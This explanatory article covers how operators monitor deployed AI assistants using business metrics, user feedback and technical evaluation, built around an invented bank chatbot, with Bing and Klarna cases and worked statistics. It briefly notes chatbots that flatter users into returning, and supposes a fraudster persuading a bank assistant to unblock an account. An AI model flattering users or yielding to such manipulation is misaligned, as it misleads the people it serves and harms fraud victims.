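# Combining business metrics and user feedback with technical evaluation when monitoring deployed AI systems

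## The three kinds of evidence about a deployed AI system

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it performs while real people use it. The system consists of the model and the prompts, tools, software and servers around it. Its operator can learn about its failures from three kinds of evidence. Business metrics measure what the operator gains or loses from the system's use, such as repeat contacts, refunds and customer retention. User feedback is explicit when people give a judgement on purpose (a thumbs-down, a survey answer, a complaint) and implicit when the operator infers one from behaviour, such as rephrasing a question or leaving. Technical evaluation scores the system's outputs against a standard the evaluator sets, using fixed test items or a sample of live conversations.

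### One wrong answer at a bank

By 2023 each of the ten largest US commercial banks had a customer-service chatbot, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. The CFPB cites reports that chatbots save about 70 cents per conversation, and this saving is a large part of why banks use them. Customers who complained to the regulator described unhelpful answers, promised disputes that never appeared on their accounts, and loops with no way to reach a person. One expected a late fee because the chatbot kept them in a loop on the day a payment was due. The CFPB also warned that wrong information about payments can lead to fees or penalties.

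In an invented example, a bank's assistant runs on a large language model. A customer asks whether there is a fee for a card payment that overdraws the account. The assistant replies that there is no fee if the customer deposits money by midnight, but the bank's real deadline is 6 p.m. The customer deposits money at 9 p.m., and the fee appears the next morning. The error came from the search software that finds help pages for the assistant, not from the language model. Engineers had updated that software a week earlier, and it now brings up an archived page with an old deadline.

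On the day of the conversation, the bank's business figures record a success because the conversation was short, no human agent joined it, and the bank saved its 70 cents. The cost comes later, as a second contact, a refunded fee or perhaps a closed account. If enough customers get the same answer, refunds rise, but the increase does not show that a help page is the cause. *Adoption Telemetry*, a 2026 paper on measuring how companies take up AI, similarly argues that an assistant can pass every benchmark while its intended users abandon it, and that usage figures then show the operator the decline but not the cause.

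The customer's reaction also changes over time. The answer was clear and welcome, so the customer might well give it a thumbs-up that afternoon. After the fee, the same customer may complain, or may pay and say nothing. A complaint would be the most useful single piece of evidence the bank has, because it links a particular answer to a particular loss, but it would not show how many other people received the wrong deadline.

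A technical test could catch the error before it costs any customer money. The bank needs only one test question about the deadline, with 6 p.m. as the right answer, and someone to run it after the search update. The test must go through the updated search software, because the model would probably answer correctly if the tester gave it the correct page. The test cannot show how many customers relied on the wrong answer or how much it cost them.

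### Benchmarks, regressions and proxies

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which an evaluator runs without real users. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents one for this kind of work, called τ-Banking. It gives an assistant 698 documents about a fictional bank's products and procedures, then sets it 97 tasks with a second language model playing the customer. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the assistant to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require the assistant to cancel it. The score depends on the final state of the bank's database, so the assistant gets no credit for a polite conversation if it changed the wrong record.

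In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single try. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test with newer models, reports a top score of 51.3%. Such scores are reliable only if the answer keys are correct. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline-support tasks, including incorrect answer keys and policies that contradict each other.

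The bank's search update caused a regression, meaning that a change to the system made it worse. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the users or the system's behaviour, and it can happen without a release. For example, if the bank introduces a student account with its own overdraft terms, the assistant will start to receive questions that the test's writers didn't anticipate.

An operator can find out whether a change helps by running an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of the system and compares the results. The bank might give half its customers a new prompt and count how many in each half come back within a week. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a difference between the halves comes from the customers themselves. But the comparison won't reveal a fault that both versions share. If both use the faulty search software, for example, both will give the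 midnight deadline.

In that experiment, repeat contacts are a proxy for whether the customer's problem was resolved, which is harder to measure. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people or systems optimise it. Suppose the bank rewards its team for the share of conversations that end without a human agent. The team could raise that share most quickly by making human agents harder to find. The customers in the CFPB's complaints who got stuck in loops and gave up would count towards the target.

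### Why tests before release are not enough

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. One reason is that a language model can answer the same question differently from one time to the next. If the bank's assistant gives the wrong deadline one time in twenty, testing that question once will catch the error only 5% of the time, and testing it ten times will catch it about 40% of the time. If a thousand customers ask the question, about fifty will get the wrong deadline.

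Evaluators deal with this by repeating each task and reporting pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For one task with a success rate of 75%, the probability of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. On τ-Banking, the best result for four in a row was 13.4%. That is low for a bank, but far higher than if success were equally likely on every task. A model with a 25.5% chance on each task would succeed four times in a row only about 0.4% of the time. So a model completes some tasks fairly dependably and others almost never, and the average score doesn't show which tasks those are.

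Test items also differ from what real customers type. *AgentWorld*, a paper from August 2026, reports an experiment on a customer-support agent already in production, with access to payment and account tools. A second language model played impatient, analytical, aggressive and anxious customers. The agent passed every conversation with the analytical customer but failed some with the others. The evidence is thin, with only 19 simulations and one graded run for each combination of customer and task. Repeat runs showed that a single grade could understate or overstate the agent's reliability. In one task with the impatient customer, the grader failed the conversation, although the agent reached the right end state in all 16 reruns. In other cases, the agent passed the graded run but had only a 23% to 50% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

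A deployed system can also fail in parts other than the model. Shi and colleagues gave models the necessary documents directly, with no search step, and the best score rose only to 39.7%. Search caused some of the failures, but reasoning over the bank's rules evidently caused more, and testing either part alone would have missed the other. Changes to the model can also do damage. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found teams that kept old models running beside new ones because the upgrade broke workflows they had tuned to the old model's behavior.

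### NIST's six categories of monitoring

The fullest official account of the field is a NIST report from March 2026. In it Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort monitoring into six categories, each with its own question. They do not assign business figures, user feedback or technical tests to the categories, but for the bank the match would be roughly this:

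- **Functionality** (does the system continue to work as intended?) calls mainly for technical evaluation: the deadline question, rerun after every change, and graded samples of live conversations.
- **Operational** monitoring (is the service consistent across its infrastructure?) draws on server logs of delays and outages, with abandoned conversations as a cross-check.
- **Human factors** (is the system transparent to people, and of high quality?) depends most on user feedback. A correct answer about overdrafts still fails if customers misread the deadline.
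- **Security** (can the system withstand attacks and misuse?) needs technical tests in which staff play the attacker. Fraud losses show up too, but only after the damage.
- **Compliance** (does the system follow laws and rules?) needs someone to check sampled conversations against the law. Complaints help to show where to look.
- **Large-scale impacts** (does the system promote human flourishing?) is the hardest to serve. The bank could study whether fees after wrong answers fall mostly on its poorest customers, but no single conversation would show it.

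None of the six covers what the operator gains or loses. Rao and colleagues measured only the AI system and the parts that interact with it directly, so business metrics serve only as indirect evidence about something else. That is a considerable omission for a bank deciding whether to keep its assistant.

The categories came from three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33, 26 and 157 people, and a review of 87 papers published by June 2025. About 200 of the participants were experts from outside government. Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers worked from notes to sort the participants' remarks by theme. The report therefore organises what practitioners find difficult, but does not measure how often these difficulties lead to failures.

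Its most interesting finding concerns human factors. The topic took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and it produced the widest range of challenges, which Rao and colleagues say could signal that it is "relatively underexplored". They are right to hedge, because their summary lists six challenges under human factors, such as weak insight into what users intend and the burden of collecting feedback, against five under functionality, and a different group of participants might have reversed that order. The gap between what practitioners talked about and what researchers had published is stronger evidence that the topic is underexplored.

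NIST has since moved from describing the problem towards a method. Its August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, sets out four stages an organisation can follow to build an assessment suited to its own system.

### Six methods and what each one misses

For someone choosing methods now, a more practical comparison is Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide that the developer of the Claude models published in January 2026. An agent, in this usage, is a system that takes actions through tools as well as answering. The guide lists these strengths and weaknesses:

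| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests, without real users | Fast and reproducible; can run on every change; put no user at risk | Take effort to build and maintain; give false confidence if they differ from real use |
| Production monitoring of live metrics and errors | Shows real behaviour at scale; catches what artificial tests miss; gives ground truth on performance | Problems reach users first; signals can be noisy; needs investment in instruments; lacks ground truth for grading |
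| A/B tests | Measure real outcomes such as retention; control for outside influences | Take days or weeks and enough traffic; cover only changes the operator deploys; show little about causes |
| User feedback | Brings up problems nobody foresaw, with real examples; often tracks the product's goals | Sparse and self-selected; leans towards severe problems; rarely explains the failure |
| Transcript reading | Builds a feel for how the system fails; catches subtle faults | Slow; does not scale; coverage is patchy; reviewers tire and differ |
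| Structured human studies with trained raters | Give the best quality judgements; suit subjective tasks; help to improve automated graders | Costly and slow; raters disagree; law, finance and medicine need experts |

The table is based on the experience of Anthropic and its customers, not on an experiment that compared the methods side by side. It lists production monitoring as both providing and lacking ground truth. These entries can both be true, though the pairing looks like a mistake. The bank's logs accurately record that the assistant said midnight and that a fee followed, but they don't show that midnight was wrong until someone compares the answer with the current rule.

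Many teams rely on the live methods and don't collect the evidence in the first row. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and production monitoring. In regulated fields, some teams spent months collecting and labelling data because no public test data existed. The sample began with the researchers' own professional contacts, so the exact share is not a reliable estimate for teams in general, but *AlphaEval* (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 27 companies with AI products. Of these, 63% had low confidence that they could tell whether a model update improved the product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating it.

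Anthropic recommends combining methods and cites the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which each layer of defence has holes that the next layer covers. This works only if the holes are in different places. One of the guide's examples, a test for a support agent that handles refunds, checks that the reply is based on what the agent's policy lookup returned. A check like that would pass the bank's midnight answer, because the reply matches the archived page exactly. A language model grading live conversations would also pass it if it read the same page. To catch the error, at least one check has to get the deadline from a source other than the assistant's own search, such as the bank's current fee schedule or a customer who has just paid the fee.

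## Choosing business measures that reveal failure

When the bank's assistant began to quote the midnight deadline, most of the figures on the bank's dashboards would not have changed. The bank is more likely to catch such an error if it chooses business measures based on the failures it fears rather than the figures it already collects. This takes five steps: listing the ways the system can fail, tracing how each failure would affect a business figure, choosing the figure that the failure would affect most directly, setting that figure's definition and normal level, and testing it against past failures.

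### From a failure to a figure

For the bank, listing and tracing might produce a table like this one. Some of the failures come from complaints the CFPB collected.

| What the assistant does wrong | What customers do next | Closest figure | What moves later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong fee deadline | Pay late, then ask for the fee back | Fee refunds to people who had asked the assistant about that fee | Account closures |
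| Promises a dispute but files nothing | Ask again when no dispute appears | Repeat contacts about the same dispute | Complaints to the regulator |
| Keeps a customer in a loop | Phone the bank, or give up | Phone calls within an hour of a chat | Account closures |
| Changes the wrong record | Ask staff to undo it | Staff corrections of the assistant's changes | Compensation payments |
| Wrongly refuses a refund | Often nothing | None | None |

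The closest figure is usually the best because unrelated events affect it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank refunds about 20,000 fees a month, give or take 1,000, and that the wrong deadline adds 300. Nobody would notice that 1.5% rise within the normal variation. But if only 400 of those refunds normally go to customers who asked the assistant about overdrafts in the previous week, the same 300 extra refunds would raise that group's count to 700.

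The definition must specify who and what the bank counts, over how many days and through which channels. If "repeat contact" leaves out phone calls, the figure will fall whenever the assistant leads people to call instead. The bank should write the definition down before it sees any results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the version that looks best.

The normal level, or baseline, needs several ordinary months of data, because overdrafts bunch up before payday. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) recommend running A/A tests continuously in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper on puzzling results at Microsoft's Bing search engine. These tests split users into two groups that get the same version, so a sound measuring system should find a significant difference between them only about 5% of the time. A measure can also move because the way it is recorded has changed.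 In one Microsoft experiment, new code slowed users down slightly after each click, yet they seemed to click more. The delay gave the tracking signal more time to reach the server, so the site recorded clicks it had previously lost.

To test the figure, the bank can look up the dates of known failures, including wrong letters and website errors from before it had an assistant, then check whether and how soon the figure moved after each one. It also needs to know how often the figure moved as much in weeks when nothing was wrong.

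### Five criteria for choosing between figures

Sensitivity is how reliably a figure moves by more than its usual noise when something goes wrong. It depends heavily on the size of the change. An A/B test needs about 900 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat contacts from 15% to 20%. For a rise from 15% to 16%, it needs more than 20,000 in each group. Businesses often care about even smaller changes. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) notes that a change of 0.5% in revenue or customer retention can matter a great deal.

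Speed is how soon a measure changes. Repeat contact within seven days takes at least a week to measure, and account closures can take months, so operators look for earlier substitutes. But reading a measure too early can mislead. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment whose measured effect rose steadily for four days, which could easily have led its owners to believe that users were growing to like the feature. Chance often produces such trends in the first days. Waiting longer does not always help, because the margin of error for several of Bing's key metrics did not shrink as an experiment ran on.

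Attribution means being able to link a change in a measure to the AI system. The bank's overall satisfaction score is hard to attribute because interest rates and branch closures affect it too. An A/B test largely solves the problem, but only for the versions it compares. *Online Controlled Experiments for Personalised e-Commerce Strategies* (2018) describes a new way of bidding for adverts that appeared to raise sales by more than the team expected. When the team looked for a mistake, they found that the old strategy appeared to have lowered the share of people who bought something by 10.8 percentage points. If that comparison is right, a new version can look excellent just because it does less damage than the old one. The bank could guard against this by keeping a small group of customers without an assistant for comparison.

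It should also be clear whether a rise in a good business measure is an improvement or a decline. Chat length is hard to interpret because a short chat may mean that the customer got a quick answer or gave up.

Finally, the figure should be hard to game. Kohavi and colleagues warn against any measure that a team can easily improve by doing something plainly wrong for the business. The bank can check by asking its staff how they would improve the figure within a week without helping any customers, and if they answer at once, the figure is a poor target.

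Few measures do well on all five criteria. Account closures have a clear direction and are fairly hard to game, but they are slow to appear and have many causes. The share of chats that end without a human stepping in is available the same day, but its direction is unclear.

### The Bing bug

The best-known case of business measures moving in a misleading direction comes from Bing, where a bug during an experiment showed some users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged the company's progress by its share of queries and its revenue, so the bug looked like a success by those measures. Users were searching again because they had not found what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts seemed better by comparison with the results. Kohavi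 and colleagues compare this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money at first but then drives customers away.

To find a better measure, they broke the number of queries into parts:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to compare versions in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each one. Queries per session can mislead, since more queries may mean that people are struggling and fewer may mean that they have given up. Sessions per user is a better measure because it should rise when people find what they need and come back for more. Total queries can rise even when results get worse. In a hypothetical example, a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries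 in total. If bad results cut this to 9.6 sessions but raise the queries per session to 2.3, total queries rise by about 10% while sessions fall by 4%.

Kohavi and colleagues give no figure for sessions per user during the bug. The incident shows that queries and revenue can mislead, but the case for sessions per user depends on an argument about why people return. That argument applies better to search engines than to other products. A bank customer who comes back three times about the same fee is not satisfied, and people may return to a chatbot every day because it flatters them, as OpenAI found in 2025.

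Search success has also become harder to measure, because an AI answer at the top of the page can satisfy a user without a click. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft asked trained judges to watch recordings of whole search sessions and mark which queries succeeded. They judged that 53.2% of queries without a click had succeeded and 6.5% of queries with a click had failed. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for ordinary traffic.

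The team then trained models to predict the judges' verdicts from scrolling, time on the page and rewording of queries. Their measure, Session Success Rate, is the average predicted success of the queries in a session. On queries without a click, the predictions scored 0.68 and an earlier rule scored 0.45, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The predictions are still too weak to trust for any single query. The judges also relied on the recordings and never asked users whether they had found what they needed.

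Hwang and colleagues tested the measure on 12 experiments in which sessions per user had changed significantly. The two measures agreed in seven, the new one did not change significantly in four, and it moved in the opposite direction in one. They agreed in six of the seven experiments that changed how Bing ranks or presents results, but in only one of the five that changed something else. Any new measure needs this kind of test against past cases, but using sessions per user as the standard means the test can't show which measure was wrong when they differed.

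Across about 4,000 other experiments, Session Success Rate showed statistically significant changes about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. Chance should produce a significant result in roughly 5% of experiments for either measure, so a ratio that high suggests Session Success Rate detects real changes in behaviour, though not necessarily changes in satisfaction. Microsoft still uses it alongside older measures, and drops it when a new page design interferes with the data used to calculate it.

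### Target metrics and guardrail metrics

Revenue can still be a useful target metric, meaning the figure a team is trying to improve, if it is paired with a guardrail metric. A guardrail metric must not worsen beyond a set limit, however much the target improves. Bing (2013) describes an experiment that added links to the results page to raise revenue per user without harming key measures of engagement. Revenue rose, so the change would have looked like a success if the team had measured nothing else. But engagement fell, probably because the links took up too much space. The team then showed fewer adverts per query, which removed the harm to users, and the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year.

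*Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, makes the same objection to using revenue as the only measure, because doing so could lead a company to cover its site with adverts. Bing combines revenue with sessions per user and other measures in a weighted score, but choosing the weights is a further problem.

A guardrail needs a sound rule for deciding whether a change has broken it. Suppose the bank says that repeat contacts must not rise by more than one percentage point, and an experiment finds a rise of 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 1.4. The rise is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the change is harmless, because a rise of 1.4 points is still plausible and would break the limit. The bank should release the change only when the whole interval lies below one point, so here it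 needs to test the change on more customers.

Keeping the list of guardrails short also helps, because people soon learn to ignore frequent false alarms. If each guardrail has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 guardrails will produce at least one false alarm in 64% of harmless experiments.

### Resolution rate and repeat contact at the bank

Suppose the bank's target is the share of chats that close without a human. Many support teams call this figure containment, and some simply count every such chat as resolved and report a resolution rate. The bank changes the assistant's prompt, and the share rises from 60% to 70%. Either the answers got better or more customers gave up. Repeat contact within seven days can separate the two, as these invented numbers for 10,000 weekly chats about fees show:

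| | Before the change | After, if answers improved | After, if customers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 6,000 (60%) | 7,000 (70%) | 7,000 (70%) |
| Of those, back within seven days about the same problem | 900 (15%) | 840 (12%) | 2,100 (30%) |
| Closed without a human and not back | 5,100 | 6,160 | 4,900 |
| Back within seven days, out of all 10,000 | 1,300 (13%) | 1,140 (11.4%) | 2,400 (24%) |

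The bank could report a 70% resolution rate in both outcomes. But if customers gave up, the assistant would have solved at most 4,900 problems, down from 5,100.

The bottom row assumes that 10% of the customers who speak to a human also come back. It is the fairest comparison because the new prompt changes which chats the assistant keeps. If the assistant starts to handle harder questions that staff used to answer, more of the customers it serves may come back even though nobody is worse off. Counting all 10,000 customers avoids that problem.

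The seven-day window would catch a customer who deposited money at 9 p.m. and saw the fee the next morning, but not one who first noticed the fee on a monthly statement. A 35-day window would catch both, but it would delay the results by a month and include more contacts about unrelated matters. The bank could use the short window to raise alarms and the long one to check them.

Some customers don't contact the bank again because they have given up on it, or because they pay the fee and forget about it. If the bank judges success by repeat contact, it counts these customers as successes. A team could also lower the repeat contact rate dishonestly by hiding the phone number or filing a second call under a different topic. The bank should therefore track how long it takes to reach a human as another guardrail, and phone a random sample of the customers who didn't contact it again.

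### Klarna's support assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published unusually detailed business figures for a support assistant. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, a customer story by the company that supplied the model, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month in 2024, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Its work was equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11, and satisfaction was on a par with human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and the page gives an estimated $40 million improvement in profit for the year.

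Most of these figures measure volume, speed or cost. The fall in repeat inquiries comes closest to measuring failure, but OpenAI's page does not define a repeat inquiry or specify a time window. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* suggested that part of the fall might come from people who did not want to deal with a chatbot. The satisfaction scores are also hard to compare, because an assistant tends to get the simpler questions while human agents get the harder ones.

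In May 2025 Klarna began to recruit human agents again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). The new scheme started with only two freelance agents, and a spokesperson said the company was still "AI-first". Siemiatkowski soon disputed the headlines about a retreat, replying that the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million errands a month (OODA Loop, *Klarna CEO*).

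By November 2025, Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. But Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had cut costs without considering the longer-term effect on them.

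In 2026 Klarna uses both AI and people for customer service. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, describes a plan in which AI provides basic service and people provide a premium one, with some of Klarna's keenest customers working part-time as agents. Siemiatkowski said their satisfaction scores were "through the roof", but gave no numbers. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of* (2026) reports that in November the company also gave a small group of users a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, which appears to be a separate product.

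Klarna's accounts do not show whether its support assistant works well, because they combine the assistant's costs with those of human staff and other operations. Customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter, up from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Revenue grew faster, so the cost fell from about 6.2% of revenue to 5.6%, but it rose from about 46 cents per active customer to 48. A supporter of the assistant could therefore cite the cost as a share of revenue, while a critic could cite the cost per customer.

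Klarna says it optimises for transaction margin, which is revenue minus the costs of processing payments, credit losses and funding. It subtracts customer service costs later, so bad support would affect that margin only once customers began to spend less.

The assistant's reported workload kept growing, so the published figures do not support the claim in some headlines that the return to human staff proved the assistant had failed. The figures also can't refute Siemiatkowski's own remark about quality. To refute it, Klarna would have to publish how repeat contacts within a fixed window changed, with separate figures for simple and difficult questions.

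### Measures for coding and other agents

When an agent does work instead of answering questions, the operator can check what happens to that work. For a coding agent, the number of changes that programmers accept is a weak measure, because accepting a change takes seconds and its faults may appear weeks later. More useful measures are the share of accepted code still in place after 30 days, the amount reverted, and the amount rewritten. Similar measures for other agents include the number of refunds that staff reverse, bookings that customers change back, or drafts that employees rewrite before sending.

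These figures need to be compared with figures for similar human work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after 30 days a team has kept 90% of an agent's changes and 96% of its own programmers' changes. The agent's changes fail two and a half times as often, which the team couldn't tell from the 90% alone. The comparison is fair only if the tasks were similar and the team labelled each change as the agent's or a person's when it was made.

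Whether people keep an agent's work is an imperfect sign of its quality. Code may survive because nobody has read it, and a team may revert a sound change because its plans have changed. Some rework also goes unrecorded, as when an employee ignores the agent's draft and writes a new one. Counting the tasks that people finish by hand after the agent has tried them would catch some of this rework.

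### Harms that no business figure shows

The last row of the table of failures has no figure. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a fee is not refundable, and the customer believes it, the bank keeps the fee. The customer doesn't come back within seven days, so that conversation would count as a success even when measured by repeat contact. Only someone who compares the refusal with the bank's rules would find the error.

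Harms to people who are not customers are even harder to see, because business metrics cover only those who deal with the operator. Suppose a fraudster persuades a bank's AI assistant to unblock an account, then uses the account to collect money from victims at other banks. The bank's metrics would show a satisfied customer and an active account. Or suppose a coding agent leaves a flaw in a clinic's booking software that exposes patients' records. The agent's developer would see only that the clinic accepted and kept the change.

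Klarna is a real example of how an AI system can affect outsiders. Mitchell reports Siemiatkowski's claim that nobody at the company lost a job to the assistant and that Klarna instead reduced the work it outsourced, but Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna did lay off workers. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that Klarna's 2024 announcement caused a sharp fall in the shares of Teleperformance, a call-centre company. Any call-centre worker who lost a job because Klarna outsourced less work was neither its customer nor its employee, so the job loss would appear in Klarna's figures only as a saving.

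Harms like these usually show up in an operator's financial results through a lawsuit, a fine or a news story, long after the event. To learn of them sooner, the operator has to look for them. It can accept complaints from people who don't have an account, and ask reviewers to check a sample of conversations for possible harm to people who weren't part of them.

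## Collecting and reading user feedback

If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund and the customer believes it, the case counts as a success in the bank's business figures. To find such cases, the bank has to ask customers what happened or look for signs of trouble in their behaviour. Both methods will capture some customers far more than others, so the bank needs to know who responds through each channel as well as what they say.

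### Ratings, reports and surveys

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect answers from the few people who feel strongly enough to press one. They work best for spotting sudden problems quickly. If thumbs-down ratings double the day after a search update, someone should read those conversations. The buttons are poor at finding errors that users can't see at the time, such as the midnight deadline. The label should therefore be a question the customer can answer on the spot, such as "Did you understand this answer?" The bank should store the reply and the system version with each rating. It should also log how many people saw the button, so that it can calculate a rate.

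Fewer people fill in a report form next to each reply, and most who do have a serious problem and think somebody will read what they write. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. They also note that users may not report a problem if it takes too much effort or they don't know they can. A good form attaches the conversation automatically, offers a short list of faults (wrong information, no answer, no way to reach a person, something else) and has a box for what the customer expected.

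The box is worth including because an explanation helps far more than just saying the answer is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend planted errors in answers to difficult questions, then had a large and a small language model revise them. Giving the correction in a comment raised the share of errors fixed by about 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Commenting only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down, raised it by about 3 and 10 points.

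The bank chooses whom to survey, ideally at random from everyone who used the assistant, so surveys are the best channel for estimating how common a problem is. Each question should cover one thing and refer to a particular event. "Did the assistant tell you anything that later turned out to be wrong?" is a good question if the bank sends it after the monthly statement. "What did the assistant say when you asked for a refund?" is better because staff can compare the answer with the bank's rules and find wrong refusals that the customer accepted.

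Small differences in how a question is worded can change the result a lot. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers about their AI tools. When it asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median answer was three times. When it asked how much more value they produced, in three differently worded questions, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do with it but matter little. Similarly, a bank customer may agree that the assistant saved time even though it didn't solve their problem.

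How many answers the bank needs depends on how precise an estimate it wants. If about 5% of customers have a problem, the bank needs roughly 1,800 answers to estimate that share to within one percentage point. If one customer in five replies, it has to invite about 9,000 customers.

### Complaints, appeals and interviews

Formal complaints come from customers who have noticed a loss, blame the bank for it and have time to write. Even one complaint may justify an investigation. For each, staff should record what the assistant said, what the customer lost and, once they know it, the cause. If the cause isn't recorded, the bank could file the deadline error under "fees" and never connect it to the search software.

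A customer who appeals asks the bank to reverse a particular decision, so the outcome also shows whether that decision was wrong. Suppose the assistant refuses 1,000 refunds, 40 customers appeal, and staff overturn 20 of those refusals. The bank can't apply that 50% rate to all 1,000 refusals, because customers with a strong case are more likely to appeal. There may also be mistakes among the 960 refusals that nobody appealed, so the bank could check a random 200 of them. If it found 10 mistakes, that would imply about 48 among the 960, more than twice as many as staff found through appeals. The refusal message should also explain how to appeal, since otherwise a low number of appeals may only mean that customers don't know they can.

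Ten or fifteen interviews can show why something went wrong, but not how often it happens. The bank should choose some customers who complained, some who left mid-chat and some who seemed satisfied. The interviewer can open the transcript, ask the customer to go through it from the start, then ask what they did next. This might reveal that customers read "your refund is pending" as a promise. The bank can then add that misunderstanding to its list of categories and use a survey to find out how common it is.

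### Rephrasing, interruption and abandonment

Behaviour provides evidence about almost everyone who uses the assistant, including people who would never fill in a form, but it is hard to interpret. A customer may rephrase a question because the assistant misunderstood it or because the first version left something out. Customers may also stop a reply halfway, either because it is wrong or because the first sentence was enough. Leaving and short chats are similarly ambiguous.

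The same behaviour can also mean different things in different products. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Nie, Guan and colleagues describe how Meta developed chatbots for social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of the signals they tried for an engaging reply was whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. With a bank's chatbot, such a quick follow-up could easily mean that the first answer failed.

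The bank can test whether a signal indicates mistakes by checking it against transcripts. It first defines the signal, for example as "a second message within two minutes that asks for the same thing". Staff then read 200 random conversations that contain the signal and 200 that don't, without knowing which are which, and mark those in which the assistant made a mistake. If they find mistakes in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, the signal is useful. If the shares are similar, the bank should drop it.

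### Turning comments into counts

Free text contains the most detail, but a manager who reads a few dozen comments will remember the vivid ones. To count them, the bank should draw a random sample and have two people sort it into categories:

1. Both people read the same 100 comments and agree on a list of categories.
2. They write a codebook that gives each category a definition, a typical example and a near miss that doesn't belong. (The codebook that Rao and colleagues published for their workshop remarks pairs each definition with sample quotations.)
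3. They add a rule for comments that fit two categories.
4. Each codes another 200 comments without seeing the other's choices.
5. They calculate an agreement score, discuss the comments they disagreed on, improve the definitions and test them on fresh comments.

The usual score for two coders is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance. Here are invented results for whether each of 200 comments says that the assistant gave wrong information:

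| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 40 | 20 |
| **First coder: no** | 10 | 130 |

The coders agree on 170 comments, or 85%. The first coder said yes to 30% of the comments and the second to 25%. By chance, they would both say yes to 7.5% (0.30 × 0.25) and both say no to 52.5% (0.70 × 0.75), so they would agree on 60%.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.63

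A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a category is rare, kappa can be low even when coders nearly always agree. Suppose both coders put 2 of the 200 comments in the category, each adds another 7 that the other leaves out, and both leave out the remaining 184. They agree on 93% of the comments, but kappa is only 0.19. The low score is reasonable because the coders agreed on only 2 of the 16 comments that either of them put in the category.

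In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled user messages in 109 chatbot conversations. They used one category for praise, one for no feedback and four for dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, objecting with a correction, objecting without one, and asking for clarification. When two of them labelled the same conversations separately, their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the six categories. Agreement usually falls as categories get finer, so the bank can trust its total number of complaints more than the split between similar types. Only five messages fitted more than one category, and the researchers kept the most informative label for each.

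A language model can sort far more comments than two people can, but the bank needs to know the model's error rates. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain it. Newer models would probably do better. At these rates, 1,000 flagged messages would imply that about 1,700 messages contained feedback (1,000 × 0.61 ÷ 0.36). That correction fails if the error rates change, so someone has to keep labeling a small sample by hand.

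### How a change of layout can hide a failure

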